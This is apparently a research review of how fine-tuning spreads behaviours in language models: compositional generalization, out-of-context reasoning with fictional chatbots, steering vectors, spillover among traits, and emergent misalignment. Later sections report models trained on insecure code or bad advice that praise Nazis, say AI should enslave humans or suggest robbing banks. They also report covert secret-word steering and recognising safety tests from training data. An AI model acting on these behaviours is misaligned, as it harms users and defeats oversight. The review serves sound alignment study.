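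Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, compared how Llama 3 models complete related sentences, such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They found that a fixed table of weights could predict the models' scores for countries from their scores for cities. They then fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on new facts about where people lived. When it learned a person's city, it also gave the right country 53.7% of the time, versus 0.78% by chance.

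Some of the weights were wrong, and these errors also affected what the model learned. The table linked Indianapolis more strongly to India than to the United States, probably because the words look alike. When the model learned that someone lived in Indianapolis, it placed that person in India. Some correct connections were too weak to have much effect. When the new facts were about chief executives, the model named the matching company only 4.3% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

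Peng and colleagues also replaced most of a model's layers with one small network and taught it pairs of cities and countries. It gave the right country for new people 97.7% of the time when the pairs were real and 22.7% when they were scrambled. As in Huang and colleagues' experiments, arbitrary links seem to carry some information, but much less than real ones.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, came closer to training an arbitrary response. They took a fact that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is on, and assigned an animal to each continent. They then fine-tuned the models on sentences about an imaginary novel in which every place has its continent's animal as its emblem. The sentences never mentioned continents. They tested whether a model trained on sentences that give Paris a crab as its emblem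 would also give a crab for Munich, which was not in the training data.

Mehri and Schütze repeated this with 11 models and 70 kinds of fact, using at least four trained examples for each answer. How well the labels spread depended heavily on the fact. The best predictor was how easily a linear classifier could extract the fact from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. Across the 70 facts, this measure's correlation with the spread of the labels was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The model's ability to state the fact was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. A model may therefore be able to state that two things share a property and still not extend a response from one to the other.

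When a fine-tuned model chose the wrong animal, the continent paired with that animal was among the classifier's top three guesses 21.5% of the time, compared with a chance rate of 8.8%, which Mehri and Schütze estimated by shuffling the wrong answers. The models seem to have spread the labels according to how they represented the places, even where that representation was wrong.

This is good evidence that an arbitrary response can spread through existing knowledge, but it doesn't clearly show whether the response spread through the shared fact or through general similarity. Paris and Munich have much more in common than a continent, and a linear classifier works well when items with the same answer already have similar representations. The labels may therefore have spread because the model represented the places as similar in many ways. Huang and colleagues' invented people are a cleaner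 test, because only the training data determined which people were grouped together.

### A prediction about warnings and refusals

The responses in these studies were single words, such as a language or an animal, and none of the experiments trained a model to warn or refuse. If the same process applies to dispositions, a disposition trained on some members of a group should spread to other members that share a stated property, whether or not the property justifies it.

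Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on descriptions of 40 invented medicines, 20 in blue boxes and 20 in white ones. The developer then trains the model to warn about alcohol for four of the medicines in blue boxes, and to answer without a warning for four of those in white boxes. The prediction is that the model will warn about the remaining medicines in blue boxes more often than about the remaining ones in white boxes. The prediction would be the same if the first 20 medicines contained the same sedative instead of coming in blue boxes. The developer would want the warning to spread only in the sedative case, but the training data has the same form in both cases.

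The theory also predicts that a warning attached to a single brand could spread when the training text uses the many-to-one layout. That layout had seemed a poor choice for this case because getting from one brand name to another takes a backward step. But sentences such as "Brelvane contains ostrimidol" and "KT-4471 contains ostrimidol" give the two names a shared answer, so training on warnings about Brelvane should also create a weight from KT-4471 to the warning. Sentences that begin with ostrimidol wouldn't have this effect in the one-layer model, because neither name would have a weight to the shared fact.

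The same arithmetic suggests that including exceptions in training could stop an unwanted spread. If half of the trained medicines in blue boxes get the warning and the other half get an explicit answer without one, their effects cancel, and the smallest-norm solution leaves untrained medicines in blue boxes with no tendency either way. This extends the two-person example, and nobody has tested it on a disposition in a large model.

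Training a model to hold a preference may not shift its related views in the expected direction. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, in line with the politics people associate with each region. Both copies changed their answers to nine political questions, but mostly in the same way. For example, both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0 out of 9, while the original model had rated it at 5.

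Terry suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoided, or may have become less coherent. Either would explain why the two changed alike. The result doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' theory, because the training included no political answers that could spread from one team's supporters to another's. But it shows that a model can be trained to prefer members of a group without picking up everything that people associate with the group.

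### How far a one-layer theory goes

Unlike in real models, names in the one-layer model begin with no meaning, and every pair of facts is equally easy to connect. All five large models did better with real languages than with wrong ones, and Mehri and Schütze found that new labels spread far better through some kinds of fact than others. The theory also can't explain why, after learning the same facts, OLMo scored 0.15 on programming languages and Qwen scored 3.63, since both have separate output and value matrices.

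The proof assumes that groups are of equal size and, for the version with two matrices, that the model's attention to the name and the relation is fixed. It shows only that training approaches a solution that meets certain necessary conditions for the smallest nuclear norm. Huang and colleagues conjecture that training reaches the true minimum, but they have not proved it for this kind of task. The result also describes where training ends up if it continues indefinitely, while developers usually stop much sooner.

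Dispositions add another difficulty because the response in the theory is a single token that always follows the same name and relation. A warning about alcohol can be several sentences long, and a model should give it when someone asks about an evening out but not when someone asks how to spell the medicine's name. A large model may learn such a response through quite different weights from those that store a person's language.

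## Acting on a description reached through another name

The studies in the last section trained models to give one-word answers. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model would behave like a chatbot it had only read about, which is closer to a disposition. They were interested in safety testing, where a model that had read about a test during training might know how to pass it even if the prompt didn't name the test.

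They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots. One document might state that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German, and another that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. No document showed Pangolin answering a question. The researchers then asked the model, in English, how Latent's assistant would reply to a question about the weather. To reply in German for the right reason, the model has to follow the path

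Latent's assistant → Pangolin → answers in German.

Every step runs forward, as in the favourable version of the medicine example. But the model that warned about Brelvane was trained to give the warning, while this model has only a description of the behaviour and must act on it.

### When the prompt names the chatbot

Berglund and colleagues began with an easier test, in which the prompt named the chatbot. They tested seven chatbots with 100 questions each. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6% on average, compared with 2% before training, and they attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. Training instead on 300 different wordings of each description, written by ChatGPT, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the score to 17%. Adding 50 examples of how each of three other chatbots behaved raised it to 37%.

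The table gives GPT-3's approximate score for each chatbot with the extra examples.

| Chatbot | Described behaviour | Test inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Always states that it is helpful, harmless and honest | General questions | 100% |
| Raccoon | Gives the opposite of an adjective | Adjectives | 70% |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | Countries | 60% |
| Narwhal | Judges whether a text is positive or negative | Lines of poetry | 10% |
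| Kakapo | Picks out the name in a text | Tweets | 10% |
| Pangolin | Answers in German | General questions | 0% |
| Albatross | Answers incorrectly | True-or-false questions | 0% |

Quokka's task takes little more than recall, because its description contains the sentence it has to produce. For most of the others, the input was enough to identify the task. Only Aardvark received countries, so a model could have learned to answer any country with its calling code, whatever the chatbot's name. Only Pangolin and Quokka received the same questions, and GPT-3 succeeded as one and failed completely as the other. The 37% therefore shows that GPT-3 had learned to do some of the described tasks, but it is weak evidence that GPT-3 used the names to choose between them.

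Even the smallest models learned to give the descriptions correctly when asked in new ways. They had more trouble acting on the descriptions, and larger models did better at this.

*Some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context* repeated this test with a later version of GPT-3 and found that the scoring had been generous. It had counted answers in which the model first named its task, for example by writing "calling code" before the number, and naming the task makes the rest easy. Excluding such answers cut the average from 34% to 17%, although adding examples of the expected format to the prompt brought it back to about the earlier level. GPT-3.5 scored around 13% under the stricter rule.

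### Why varied wording may help

Berglund and colleagues found that paraphrases were essential but did not establish why. A likely reason is that a model can memorise 300 identical sentences as a single string, predicting each word from the exact words before it. When the wording varies, the name "Pangolin" is one of the few reliable predictors of "German", so training should strengthen a link between the two that also works in new sentences.

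The paraphrases also vary the order of the name and the behaviour. "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the behaviour first, so the model has to predict the name from it. Berglund and colleagues suggested shuffling the items because of the reversal curse.

In a dataset of fixed size, paraphrasing 10% of the descriptions was enough for the trained model to beat the untrained one. Including examples of other chatbots without any paraphrases gave no improvement. The follow-up experiments added more imaginative rewordings, such as poems and reports, which raised the calling-code score by about 70 points and the German score from 0% to 20% but made little or no difference to the other tasks.

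### When the prompt gives only an alias

For the harder test, each chatbot had two aliases. One named its maker, as in "Latent's AI assistant", and the other named a feature, as in "the AI assistant with a 64k context window" (the amount of text it can take in at once). For each chatbot, 200 further documents linked the aliases to its name without mentioning its behaviour. For the three extra chatbots only, the training data also included examples with the reasoning from alias to name to behaviour written out.

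The best average score was 9%, from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The same model's seven scores averaged about 23% when the prompt gave the names. Most scores on individual tasks were close to zero, except on the task of answering in German, which GPT-3 models did for most test questions with one wording of the prompt.

The German answers must have come from the training documents, since the prompt was in English and did not mention German. Berglund and colleagues argue that out-of-context reasoning is the only explanation for these answers, but the model may not have connected Latent to German through Pangolin. GPT-3 had scored 0% on German when the prompt named Pangolin directly. That prompt was worded differently, which may explain the contrast, but a model that linked Latent to Pangolin and Pangolin to German should answer in German more readily when the prompt names Pangolin.

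Alternatively, hundreds of sentences about answering in German may have made the model more likely to answer in German when acting as any unfamiliar assistant. The scores cannot rule this out because they measure only whether each chatbot did its own task. Quokka's aliases received the same questions as Pangolin's, so counting the German answers given under Quokka's aliases would largely settle the question.

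### From behaviour to name

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl. Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently been behaving like one of the three, and asked for its name.

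With no prior conversation, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more answers in German, it did so at least 84% of the time, and no other name reached 1%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o connected the behaviour with the described chatbot, but only for Pangolin. It did not reliably identify Albatross, and answers full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

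Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for the success with Pangolin. GPT-4o may have worked out a description of the behaviour and then recalled whose description it was. Or training may have given the name and the description similar internal representations, so that German text activated both. They suggest that only a model doing the first could answer a question such as "Which chatbot would *not* have given these answers?"

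They also trained GPT-4o to behave like Axolotl, in seven rounds of fine-tuning on answers with more and more words that began with vowels. A copy already trained on descriptions of the three chatbots used such words half the time after four rounds, while a copy without that training needed all seven to reach that level. Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can evidently make the behaviour easier to train. The name may not have mattered, though, since sentences about starting words with vowels might speed up this training whichever chatbot they described.

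### Inference from scattered clues

A model can also work out what a name refers to when no document describes it. Evans calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning, and his main example is *Connecting the Dots*, a 2024 paper by Treutlein and colleagues. In one of its tasks, a model trains on many statements of the distance or direction between known cities and a city given a code name, such as "City 12345". Each statement fits many places, so the model has to combine them to identify the city. After training, it can name the real city and answer other questions about it without any of the clues in the prompt. In another task, the model trains on inputs and outputs of a function with a made-up name and can then describe the function in words or code.

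This has an important feature of transfer of function, because the code name comes to elicit responses the model had learned for the real city. It differs from the alias test because the model had learned a great deal about the city before fine-tuning, whereas it learned about Pangolin only through fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning adds to the network

In several tasks like these, fine-tuning makes a simple change to the model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied the city and function tasks in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, along with a task in which a model is trained to always choose the riskier option. The training text never calls the options risky, yet the model afterwards describes itself as inclined to take risks.

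Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. At each token, the extra weights add something to the model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The additions could in principle be different for every token. The researchers compared them for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had therefore done roughly this:

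new state = old state + *v*,

where *v*, known as a steering vector, has nearly the same direction whatever the text is about. Wang and colleagues then discarded the extra weights and trained a single vector directly, which produced the same kind of generalization. For a model trained to choose safe options, the words closest to the vector's direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

They suggest that the original model already represents ideas such as risk and uses them in many kinds of answer. During training, the model learns a direction that pushes it toward one of these ideas, which affects both its choices and how it describes itself.

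Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained to write insecure code or to steer users into saying a secret word (*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, 2025). The table shows how often each model's answers matched its trained behaviour.

| Trained behaviour | Small LoRA adapter | Single trained vector |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
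| Insecure code | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 66% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 56% | 61% |

The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and neither worked well for the other behaviour. So each vector pushes the model toward one particular behaviour, not toward accurate self-description in general.

In the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the code name. This is more like giving the name a meaning than steering the model in general, because the vector has no direct effect on questions that omit the name.

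Neither team examined the Pangolin chatbots. One fixed push toward German would not produce the different behaviours of seven chatbots, but a fixed vector can have different effects in different contexts. In a fourth task, a model had to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Wang and colleagues reproduced this with a single vector added at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger. The rest of the network evidently combined the vector with the content of the prompt. Only the behaviour of a model trained on the chatbots, tested under different names, can therefore show that it ignores their names, and finding a constant vector in it would not.

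### Telling a general push from a derived relation

A model may pass the Latent test without connecting Latent to Pangolin if training has made it more likely to speak German in general. Asking the same question under other names can help distinguish this from the model connecting the two names, because a general tendency would make German answers more likely under those other names too.

| Prompt | General push toward German | Derived relation |
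|---|---|---|
| Latent's assistant | German | German |
| The assistant of a company that makes a different described chatbot | German | That chatbot's behaviour |
| The assistant of a company that was not in training | German | English |
| Latent's assistant, in a copy trained on documents that link Latent to a different chatbot | German | That chatbot's behaviour |

These controls work like the ones for the medicine with three names. The control in the last row is the strictest, because the two copies differ only in which chatbot the documents link to Latent. *Story Imprinting* (2026) studies whether models pick up habits from story characters and uses a similar control, training on a second dataset with the characters' habits swapped.

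Berglund and colleagues did use a control in another experiment, though it tested something different. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model on the chatbot descriptions and then rewarded it for the film reviews it wrote as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to one point and a review in German earned ten more, but the prompts were in English and did not mention German. After 500 training steps, the model wrote in German 88% of the time. A control copy had the same fine-tuning without the descriptions of Pangolin, and it never earned the larger reward.

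The descriptions clearly made the difference, but removing them also removed hundreds of sentences about answering in German. The control copy may therefore have lacked a general push toward German as well as the link to Pangolin. Attributing the German descriptions to a different chatbot in the control's training data would have separated these two effects.

Berglund and colleagues also checked how the rewarded model answered under two other names. German became more common under those names too, but the increase was at least ten times smaller than for Pangolin. This shows that a response can stay largely tied to one name, though here the model had been rewarded for German only under that name. The share of Spanish in the answers of a chatbot that the documents described as Spanish-speaking rose from 0.01% to 0.15%. Berglund and colleagues see this as a hint that the model had also learned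 to use whatever language its description called for, but the effect is tiny.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the alias test with a newer model, so the best score is still the 9% from 2023. Evans notes that GPT-3, one of the models tested, is much weaker than recent models at combining facts.

Training models on descriptions has become common. *Social Priors* (2026) calls fine-tuning on synthetic documents a standard way to give a model a particular belief or behaviour for research. The datasets have also grown. *AuditBench* (2026) used 40,000 documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 for each behaviour it studied, compared with 300 for each chatbot in 2023. In 2025, Anthropic trained models on documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a test. The set in favour of the practice contained about 150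 million tokens, and the set against it about 92 million. Most of the change in behaviour came within roughly the first 59 million tokens.

Descriptions still seem to work less well than examples. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) trained models on documents about AI systems that follow a written charter. For two of the charter's clauses, the researchers replaced the examples of models following them with the same amount of general description. The training then had less effect on how well the models followed those clauses.

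The recent experiment closest to the alias test used computer programs with made-up names. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) first trained models on the code of some programs together with worked examples. They then trained the models on the code of other programs without examples, and asked what those programs would output. After both stages, Qwen3-14B was right 37% of the time, while neither stage achieved much by itself. As in 2023, varied wording was essential, and the models did better when the code was in the prompt.

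Some of the programs only ran two others. "Blorp", for example, might run Snurg and then Zibble, and the code for those two was in separate documents. To run Blorp, a model had to go from its name to the other two names and then carry out what it had learned about each. Models had some success when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, the smaller models failed and only GPT-4o showed some ability.

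This task is harder than following an alias because it involves two programs and a calculation. GPT-4o's partial success suggests that a current model might do much better than 9% as Latent's assistant. But GPT-4o did no better than chance when Balesni and colleagues asked it to combine two newly learned facts without writing anything down. A model that reasons in writing first would probably recall that Latent makes Pangolin and then answer in German. It is unknown whether a current model would answer in German if it had to reply immediately.

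## How training one value or trait shifts others

Training a language model for one trait usually changes other traits too. For example, a model trained to be more cooperative may also become less caring, or more willing to help with something harmful. Researchers call these side effects spillover. In the Pangolin experiments, documents stated which name went with which behaviour, but in most studies of spillover, researchers don't teach the model a link between the two traits. Any connection then has to come from pretraining, the training examples or the training process itself.

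Training one trait may change a second because the model has learned that the two are related, or because the test questions resemble the training examples. Training may also shift the model's whole character, so that it answers like a different kind of speaker in every conversation. A researcher who measures only whether the second trait changed cannot tell which explanation is correct.

### Spillover among 24 traits

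Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured spillover among 24 traits, including narcissism, power-seeking, honesty, cooperation and the tendency to claim to be sentient. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model (which has had pretraining but no training as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They induced each trait in up to four ways:

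- a system prompt that told the model to have the trait
- eight example answers in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, in which answers that showed more of the trait earned a higher reward.

Another model then scored the answers to at least 100 test questions for every trait, from 0 to 100. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = score on B after inducing A − score on B before.

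Hunter and colleagues converted each score s to ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s)), which stretches differences near the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 100 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 60. They then divided by the standard deviation of the converted scores, so a spillover of 0.5 means B rose by half a standard deviation.

The analysis excludes 24 of the 240 main runs because the intended trait barely changed. In the median successful run, the other traits changed 27% as much as the trained one, counting increases and decreases alike. Some of this is expected because traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation overlap by definition.

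Hunter and colleagues then looked for ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. In the table, a correlation of 1 means that a method ranked all the effects correctly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning in the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training the other traits | 0.58 |
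| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 at best |
| Fine-tuning on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, of B on A | 0.18 |

All three models in the first row learned from the same examples, which may explain their agreement as much as the models themselves do. An answer written to show risk-taking also has a tone and a level of confidence, and the model can learn those too.

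### A different kind of symmetry

Hunter and colleagues trained A in one copy of a model and B in another, then compared how much training A shifted B with how much training B shifted A. This comparison tests a different kind of symmetry from Sidman's, in which a learner trained to go from A to B must use that link backward. Neither copy had learned a link it could reverse, so a model that always fails Sidman's test could still show perfectly symmetrical spillover.

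With supervised fine-tuning, the effect of training trait A on trait B often differed a lot from the effect of training B on A. For example, training models to be honest and humble lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training them to be narcissistic lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. With reinforcement learning, the effect in one direction predicted the effect in the other much better, with a correlation of 0.56.

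If transfer were symmetric, a developer could train a test model to be spiteful, see which harmless traits rose along with spite, and then take care when training those traits. After supervised fine-tuning, this check would miss a lot.

### Changes that come with any training

The poor symmetry may be partly due to what Hunter and colleagues call drift, the average change in a trait when they trained the others. If each trait tends to change by about the same amount whichever other trait a developer trains, the effect of training A on B depends mainly on B's drift, and the reverse effect mainly on A's, so the two need not match. Drift alone predicted the spillover from supervised fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.58, so much of that spillover depended little on which trait they trained.

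In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model more inclined to claim sentience (0.72) and to comply with harmful requests (0.56), and less caring toward the user (−0.99). Across the 24 traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between this model and its base version. Fine-tuning of almost any kind seems to undo some of the training that made the model an assistant.

That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on examples meant to show no particular trait moved its traits only about half as much as typical spillover did. The trait examples may share something the neutral ones lack, such as a more opinionated style. Which model wrote the answers also matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on neutral answers from three other models, and it clearly moved toward the traits of two of them.

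Supervised fine-tuning on cooperation had the most worrying side effects of any prosocial trait. Averaged over the three models, it raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered both agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52. In people, cooperation goes with the opposite pattern. At least some of this is probably drift that also occurs when other traits are trained. Training Qwen3.5-9B on other traits raised its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average and lowered its care for the user by an average of more than 0.52.

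Some of the rest may be due to the resemblance between cooperation and harmful compliance. The harmful compliance test asks the model to help someone harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group, and agreeing to help is also a natural way to show cooperation. The result could therefore occur without the model deriving a relation between the two traits.

The evidence for shifts in character is better. Across the runs, 19 of the traits tended to move together in three groups, and these groups were much the same in each model. Narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence formed one group. Agreeableness and caring formed another, with spite and punitiveness moving the opposite way. Honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics formed the third. However, Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so the individual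 figures are less certain than the overall patterns.

### Favourite teams and political opinions

Terry's experiment on sports teams, described in an earlier section, tested whether a trained preference for a team would spread to politics through the team's region. Terry trained the Southern and coastal copies of the model on just under 100 one-line answers each about their favourite team, and wrote down the political questions in advance.

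Both copies became more supportive of the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one, instead of moving apart. They also spread their probability more widely across the ratings than the original model, which had put more than 95% on a single rating for eight of the nine questions.

The copies were also inconsistent in defending their new answers, which looks more like confusion than a new political outlook. When Terry asked the Southern copy why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, it sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it had meant 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right.

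The result is evidence against spread along the expected relation, at least with this small dataset, and it fits drift much better. A third copy trained on favourite foods would help settle this. If it gave similar political answers, neither the regions nor the sports would have mattered.

### Moral worth, grammar and price

Traits can move together because the model never fully separated them. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models distinguish between moral goodness, grammatical correctness and high price. They did not train the models, so their results concern connections that exist before any fine-tuning on a value.

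The researchers wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions for each action with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. In a second set, they kept the grammar correct and added a cheap or expensive object to the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. People rated the first set for morality and for grammar, and the two ratings were almost unrelated (r = 0.05).

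Many models confused moral value with grammaticality or price. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, it rated a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, and a sentence about paying for clean water projects 9.29. The closed models that Cho and colleagues tested didn't confuse morality with grammar, but some confused it with price, including GPT-5.4 nano, whose economic and moral ratings had a correlation of 0.46.

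The price results are harder to interpret because Cho and colleagues compared the models with retail prices, not with human ratings of the sentences' economic value. People asked to rate the economic value of a sentence about selling fake medicine next to an expensive clock might also consider more than the clock.

Moral content affected the ratings of grammar and price, but bad grammar and low prices hardly affected the moral ratings. To test whether moral content was the cause, Cho and colleagues found the direction in the model's internal state that separated good actions from bad ones, then reversed the state along that direction while the model rated prices. In Qwen2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between the model's ratings and the real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

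This is confusion between similar representations and involves no derived relation. It may come from ordinary language, in which "good" describes deeds, sentences and purchases. If the representations overlap this much, training one kind of value could plausibly shift another, but Cho and colleagues have not tested that.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case of spillover is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe their discovery of it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

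The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked ordinary questions unrelated to code, it also began to give harmful advice, praise Nazi ideology and say that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, while the original model never did. The rate depends heavily on the questions, and was 6% on a broader set of 48. The rate reached about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

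Betley and colleagues also trained copies on secure code, and on the same insecure code with a request that gave the user's reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither kind of copy became broadly misaligned. The researchers concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the code. This contrast doesn't hold in every model. Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the teaching version.

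Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect without insecure code by training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect, although a reward gives the model much less information than an example answer does.

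### The case for a shared persona

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to a persona, a character that the model has learned to imitate. Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, some malicious. A malicious speaker is more likely to give bad medical advice, so strengthening that character helps the model match the training examples. The same character also recommends crimes and wants to rule the world, so those answers become more likely too. Training spreads between these answers because they share a character, much as it spreads between items that share a fact.

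To find such characters, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many features, each with its own direction. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad examples, then added each one to the original GPT-4o. Ten strongly affected misalignment. The one with the largest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned copies behave better.

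A more direct hint is that some reasoning models in their experiments, after being rewarded for wrong answers, wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

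Nadaf's experiment came closest to showing that training needs such a character to spread. Nadaf had the 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers after two different introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal state had to reflect who was supposedly speaking. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, so Nadaf combined them into one small set of directions. Nadaf then either removed these directions from the model's internal state throughout fine-tuning on bad advice or added them to a model without that fine-tuning.

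| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona directions removed during training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed during training | 27.5% |
| Original model with the persona directions added at full strength | 45.4% |

Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect. Together, these results are good evidence that the persona directions can produce broad misalignment. They are weaker evidence that the directions explain why the effects of narrow training spread, because removing them also reduced the model's rate of bad advice on the trained subject from 90% to zero. Any method that stops a model from learning to give bad advice will also stop that advice from spreading. Removing the directions after the model had already learned to give bad advice eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

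The effect is also easy to reverse, at least in GPT-4o. After Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned copy on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although the training that caused the misalignment had been on code. If a few directions control much of the behaviour, one would expect such narrow training to improve it broadly.

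*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful training also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. When models fine-tuned on harmful data answered questionnaires in various roles, they chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent across attempts. Terry's copies also became less consistent, without any harmful training.

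### The case that it is "not magical"

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the spread is ordinary generalization by resemblance, and that talk of an evil persona obscures this. They collected 822 questions from real users that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal state for each question was from its average state for the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average drew more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and training set, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models without fine-tuning.

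The relationship is real, but the correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions at similar distances, which removes much of the variation, and they reported the layer where the correlation was strongest. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the accuracy for individual questions. Using the model's internal states from before fine-tuning, they predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in how it later answered.

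Format also makes a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. On average, this cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half. Betley and colleagues had found earlier that their models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in the form of a Python program.

Li and colleagues next argue that there is no single direction of misalignment. In one model, the directions from training on medical and on financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

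This is a strong objection to the idea of a single universal evil character, but Wang and colleagues did not propose one. They found ten features, which different training sets activated to different degrees. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety across eight models and 13 training sets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways.

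Finally, Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil. They report that distance from the training examples predicted harmfulness after fine-tuning but not after the instruction, where the average correlation was −0.08. But the correlations after the instruction varied widely across the four models (−0.08, −0.28, −0.66 and 0.69). In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 after the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so distance predicted harmfulness about as well in both cases.

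The two accounts are more compatible than the title of Li and colleagues' paper suggests. Training may strengthen a malicious character, and the model may adopt it more readily when a question resembles the ones it trained on. Adding persona directions makes an untrained model misaligned, which is hard to explain if the effect is purely local. But the format of a question also matters a lot, which is hard to explain if training changes the model's character completely. Both effects seem to be present, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

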